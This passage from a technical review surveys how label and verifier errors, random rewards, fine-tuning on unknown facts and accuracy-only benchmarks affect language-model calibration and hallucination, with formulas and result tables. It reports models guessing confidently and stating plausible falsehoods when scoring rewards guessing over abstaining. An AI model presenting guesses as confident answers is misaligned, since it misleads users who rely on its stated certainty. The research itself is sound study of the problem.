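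Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts. They propose checking some answers independently and using the results to make accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely.

### Improvement from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that a model can improve even when its rewards are unrelated to its answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

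Random rewards favour no answer on average, so researchers disagree about where the improvement comes from. Shao and colleagues think it comes from clipping, which limits how much each update can change the model. They think clipping strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduces the contrast between Qwen and Llama and attributes it to test problems in Qwen's earlier training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

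Contamination may be only part of the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that training with random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are, and Gupta and Joshi note that the paper found gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that random rewards can bring out abilities a model already has. It trained OLMo-2 on meaningless token sequences with random rewards, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the sequences came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

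These findings make experiments with wrong keys harder to interpret. A model that improves with mostly wrong keys may have learned little from the correct ones, since it might have improved with random rewards too. Qwen3-4B-Base's gain of 11 points with 90% inactive noise could be an example. A fairer test would also train the model with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, then compare the results on problems written after the model's training data were collected. It should also include model families other than Qwen, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

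### What happens to calibration

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhu and Kang measured calibration, and Gupta and Joshi tabulate only accuracy, reward and similar training outcomes. So there seems to be no direct evidence on calibration after training with deliberately wrong keys. Zhu and Kang found that the model's output entropy was on average 9% lower with wrong keys than with correct ones. They interpret this as overconfidence, but lower entropy, like RobustFT's low perplexity, shows only that the model was more certain.

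In theory, maximising the average reward should produce overconfidence, because it favours certainty just as minimising the mean absolute error does. Suppose a type of problem has two plausible answers, and the key contains the first in 80% of cases. Choosing the first answer 80% of the time earns an average reward of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while always choosing it earns 0.8. A model trained to maximise this reward would therefore give the same answer each time the question was repeated, and would appear completely confident by that measure. Unlike random label errors in classification, random errors in the key would not make such a model underconfident.

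Experiments with ordinary answer keys also found overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and found that its confidence rose during training, while its calibration error on competition mathematics increased from 0.312 to 0.362. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model trained only on correctness rewards stated 85 to 100% confidence on every question. It looked well calibrated on one set of everyday questions only because it happened to answer most of them correctly.

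*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that developers have to train calibration separately. Its method, CREDO, reads the model's confidence from the relative probabilities of two reserved tokens and trains the model so that this number predicts whether the answer is correct. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration than competing methods in mathematics and programming. But if the verifier uses a faulty key, such a method calibrates the model to the key instead of the truth. As in classification, the model's confidence would be too low where it never reproduces the key's errors and too high where it shares them.

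## What label errors explain about unreliable answers from deployed models

Wrong labels are only one possible cause of hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that chatbots state confidently. A model may also hallucinate because its training text barely covered the subject, because developers rewarded it for guessing, or because later training damaged what it had learned earlier. All of this can happen when every label is correct, so a false answer is weak evidence that the training data were false.

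### False text and missing facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat errors in the training text as one of several factors in hallucination. They cite studies in which language models repeated falsehoods from their training data. But their main result is that a model trained to predict text will write false statements even if that text contains no errors.

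The proof compares writing statements with marking them. Suppose a model has to mark a list of statements, half of them true ones drawn from the training text and half random false ones. Any language model can do this if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. With |V| for the number of valid ones, the result is

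error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in marking − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the model's total probability for the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text. It is a weak measure of miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues expect it to be small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could lower its cross-entropy loss just by rescaling those probabilities.

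For example, each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the model has never seen someone's birthday, it classifies dates as right or wrong no better than chance, with an error rate of about 50%. The formula then implies that nearly every date it writes for that person will be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many birthdays are missing from the training text with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. They count the facts that appear exactly once, since many one-off facts suggest that many others don't appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model (one that has had only pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact lower bound also subtracts 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. If δ is zero, the bound is 18% with 100 million examples but only 8% with one million,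 so the rule of thumb is accurate only with a lot of data.

A model can repeat a learned error every time it is asked, as the first section noted, but if it never learned the fact at all, its guesses tend to vary. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Asking a question several times will therefore catch many guesses but few learned errors.

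Language models can miscount letters, a mistake that has nothing to do with factual knowledge. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Language models process text as tokens of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to identify. R1, a reasoning model from the same company, wrote the letters out one by one and got the right answer. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, R1 avoided the mistake without better labels.

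### Why guessing pays

The proof concerns base models. Later training can teach a model to abstain, which is why OpenAI's summary of the research, *why language models hallucinate*, stresses that hallucinations aren't inevitable. But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's expected score, however unsure it is. A model that is 30% sure can expect 0.3 points from a guess and 0 from abstaining.

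Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with factual errors might earn 5 or 6. The answer-key rewards in the previous section create the same incentive to guess during training, because "I don't know" doesn't match the key.

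A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, a model that is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p) × L

and should answer only if p is above L/(1 + L).

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
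| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in school exams. The proposal is new in stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it, and in doing this in the main benchmarks instead of in separate hallucination tests.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) added experiments in the later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. They gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, asking each question once on its own and once with a note that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

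| Model and question | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

On the plain questions, o4-mini has the higher accuracy even though more than three quarters of its answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini was fairly good at abstaining on questions it was likely to get wrong. When told to guess, it answered about 62% more of the questions. Assuming its other answers stayed the same, it got only 9% of these extra questions right, compared with 43% of those it had answered without being told to guess. A leaderboard that counts only right answers gives no credit for these abstentions.

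### A check that lowers accuracy

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether such a leaderboard would discourage a simple remedy, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. They tried this on four frontier models in February 2026. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
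|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but accuracy still fell for all four models. A developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. When the question stated the scoring, the two-answer method raised the score of every model at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

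Stating the penalty without the check raised GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, but it was not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time. They were clearly overconfident even when the question stated the penalty for a mistake.

This is good evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing. It's less clear how much those scores have shaped any particular model, because the experiment tested finished models rather than training new ones under different scoring. Kalai and colleagues also accept that ordinary users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question.

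### Larger models that answer instead of abstaining

Abstention had already become rarer in some earlier models. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared several families of models that developers had made larger and trained further with fine-tuning or human feedback. The models did better on questions that people find easy, but even among these, the larger and more heavily trained models had no range of difficulty in which a user could safely rely on their answers.

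Science Media Centre Spain quoted the researcher Andreas Kaltenbrunner on the other main finding, that these models tended to give plausible wrong answers when they could have avoided the question. Schellaert said in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that supervision by users won't solve this, because people rely on the models too much and fail to recognise wrong results. This fits the experiment by Wen and colleagues described earlier, in which people approved more wrong answers after training had made the answers more convincing.

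The study can't show how much of the change comes from bad labels. Human feedback may reward certainty, as explained earlier, but the models also differed in size and training data.

Zhou and colleagues also collected dozens of examples of the same problems in newer models: o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model. They call the examples anecdotal, so this evidence shows that the problems persisted but not how often they occurred. The SimpleQA results above suggest that there is no longer a single trend. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.5 a third, while Gemini 3 Pro declined about 1%. The tests are too different for a direct comparison with the 2024 results, but they do show that a modern model can decline many questions.

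### True labels that cause false answers

Fine-tuning on true answers can also make a model hallucinate. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) began by working out which facts a model already knew. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S with ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, and 36% of the facts in their collection were unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

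The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After 5 to 10 passes over the data, when accuracy on held-out questions was highest, it had learned few of them and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and accuracy was lower. A straight line fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set consists of unknown facts, learning all of them should cause a fall of 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. The measured fall was also 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

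The damage was worst when the original model knew none of the training facts. In that case, accuracy on test facts the model had reliably known was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Every training answer was a real fact from a public database, so cleaning the labels would not have helped.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the true answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The table shows the effect on 100 test questions when half the training facts are unknown and training stops early.

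| Training label for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36 | 22 | 41 |

The relabelled model gives far fewer wrong answers than the other model, but its accuracy is lower, so it would rank lower on most leaderboards. It is also less prone to overfitting. It was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, both with early stopping and after 50 passes through the training data.

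### Habit or interference

The harm also spread to kinds of question not in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning a habit of answering without knowing, but they had tested only one model. A later study, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), reproduced the effect with two Qwen 2.5 models and a Llama 3.1 model, but supports a different explanation. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. Training on known facts alone did not cause this fall.

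They then trained models on invented facts, some about realistic names, such as a city called "Bergadena", and others about random strings of characters. The facts about random strings caused almost no forgetting, even when there were a million of them, while those about realistic names caused more forgetting as their number grew. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model could start to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The new facts seem to interfere with stored facts about similar names. The result counts against the idea that the model runs out of room, and against the idea that it forgets because it learns a habit of answering without knowledge, since both kinds of invented fact should teach that habit.

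Kaplan and colleagues reduced the forgetting with self-distillation. They train the model on known facts for one pass, freeze a copy of it, and then continue training with the loss

cross-entropy + λ × D(frozen copy‖current model)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in earlier sections. The extra term charges the model for moving away from the predictions of the frozen copy. It is close in spirit to early-learning regularisation, which also ties a model to its own earlier predictions.

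With this loss, accuracy on the held-out known facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Accuracy on the known facts was 91% with self-distillation, compared with between 78% and 84% with weight decay and LoRA. Self-distillation also reduced the drop in factual accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7 when the model was trained on 15,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection.

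Self-distillation doesn't distinguish true labels from false ones, however, so a model that learns new facts this well will probably learn new falsehoods just as well. Another of Kaplan and colleagues' methods may suit unreliable labels better. They trained only the attention layers, the parts of the model that pass information between tokens, and kept the rest fixed. The model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and kept an accuracy of 93.1% on the held-out facts. This method should keep out most false facts too, though they didn't test it with wrong labels. It is no use if the training is meant to teach the model new facts.

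### Temperature scaling with noisy validation labels

Developers can adjust a model's confidence after training without changing its answers. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues made popular, divides every score z by the same number T before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. Developers choose the T with the lowest cross-entropy loss on a validation set, so the quality of the result depends on the accuracy of the validation labels.

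Suppose a two-class model gives every answer a confidence of 0.99 and is right 95% of the time. With correct validation labels, the best T is 1.56, which lowers the confidence to 0.95. Now suppose annotators have flipped 10% of the validation labels at random. The share of labels the model matches is

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

so the model appears to be right only 86% of the time. The best T rises to 2.53 and the confidence falls to 0.86. Before the adjustment, the model was overconfident by 4 points, and now it is underconfident by 9. A system that answers only when its confidence is above 0.9 would stop answering altogether.

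If the developers know the noise rate, they can use the earlier correction for random noise to recover the true accuracy, (0.86 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.95. The correction fails for systematic errors, which make the measured accuracy too high rather than too low. In the earlier "Africa" example, the model gives the wrong topic to a tenth of the stories, matching the labels on 90% of them, and is right on 95% of the rest. If the validation labels come from the same rule, the measured accuracy is 94.5%, while the true accuracy is 85.5%. Temperature scaling would then leave the model overconfident by about 9 points on average. Even with correct labels, a single T could not lower the confidence on those stories without lowering it on all the others.

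Checking some validation labels by hand avoids much of this problem and takes little work, because temperature scaling fits only one number, T. With 500 checked examples, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 95% of the time will usually be within two points of its true accuracy. But temperature scaling changes only the probabilities, so it doesn't stop a chatbot from writing "definitely" when it should write "perhaps".

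### Rewards for stated confidence

Reinforcement learning can train the confidence that a model states in its answer. A reward for correctness alone can't do this, because a right answer gets the same reward whatever confidence the model states. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, cited in the previous section for the overconfidence that results, is about training models to reason about their uncertainty.

One suitable reward uses the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting that squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the stated confidence, the reward is

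c − (s − c)²

If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a model that states a confidence of 1 earns 1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.40. Stating 0.5 raises the average to 0.45, and stating 0.7 raises it to 0.49, the highest possible. The PPO-C reward from an earlier section never favours an intermediate value.

The first c in the formula also matters because, without it, a model could earn the top reward by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0. Kalai and colleagues make the same objection to using calibration error as a measure of hallucination, since a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. With the first c included, an answer that is right with probability p earns an average reward of at most p², so the model does best to pick the answer most likely to be right.

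Errors in the answer key affect this reward much as they affect temperature scaling. If 10% of the answers in a two-option key are wrong at random, a model that is right 95% of the time learns to state 86% confidence. The reward can correct overconfidence that comes from guessing, but not a false belief when the key contains the same error.

### Tracing an error to its cause

Some developers now publish figures that take abstention into account. According to Kalai and colleagues, the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 uses a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. This kind of score helps users compare models, but they can't tell from it whether the wrong answers came from false text, missing facts or a habit of guessing.

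The two-answer check is a rough way to separate guesses from learned errors. It removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and about a third from Claude Opus 4.5, which had already declined many questions. In those cases the model had contradicted itself, which suggests guessing more than a firmly learned error. Learned falsehoods are most likely to be among the remaining wrong answers, which the models gave on between 9% and 20% of all questions. But that range is not an estimate of how often label errors cause wrong answers, because a model can make the same bad guess twice, conflicting training texts can make it contradict itself, and the benchmark's own key may contain mistakes.

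Overconfidence is just as hard to trace, since instruction tuning can cause it without any added label errors, as Huang and colleagues found.

Firmly attributing a model's unreliable answers to label errors requires training the same model twice, once on the original labels and once on corrected ones. Zhu and Kang made this comparison on database questions, as described in the previous section. Outsiders cannot make it for a commercial chatbot without its training data, and even the developer would first have to find the wrong labels.
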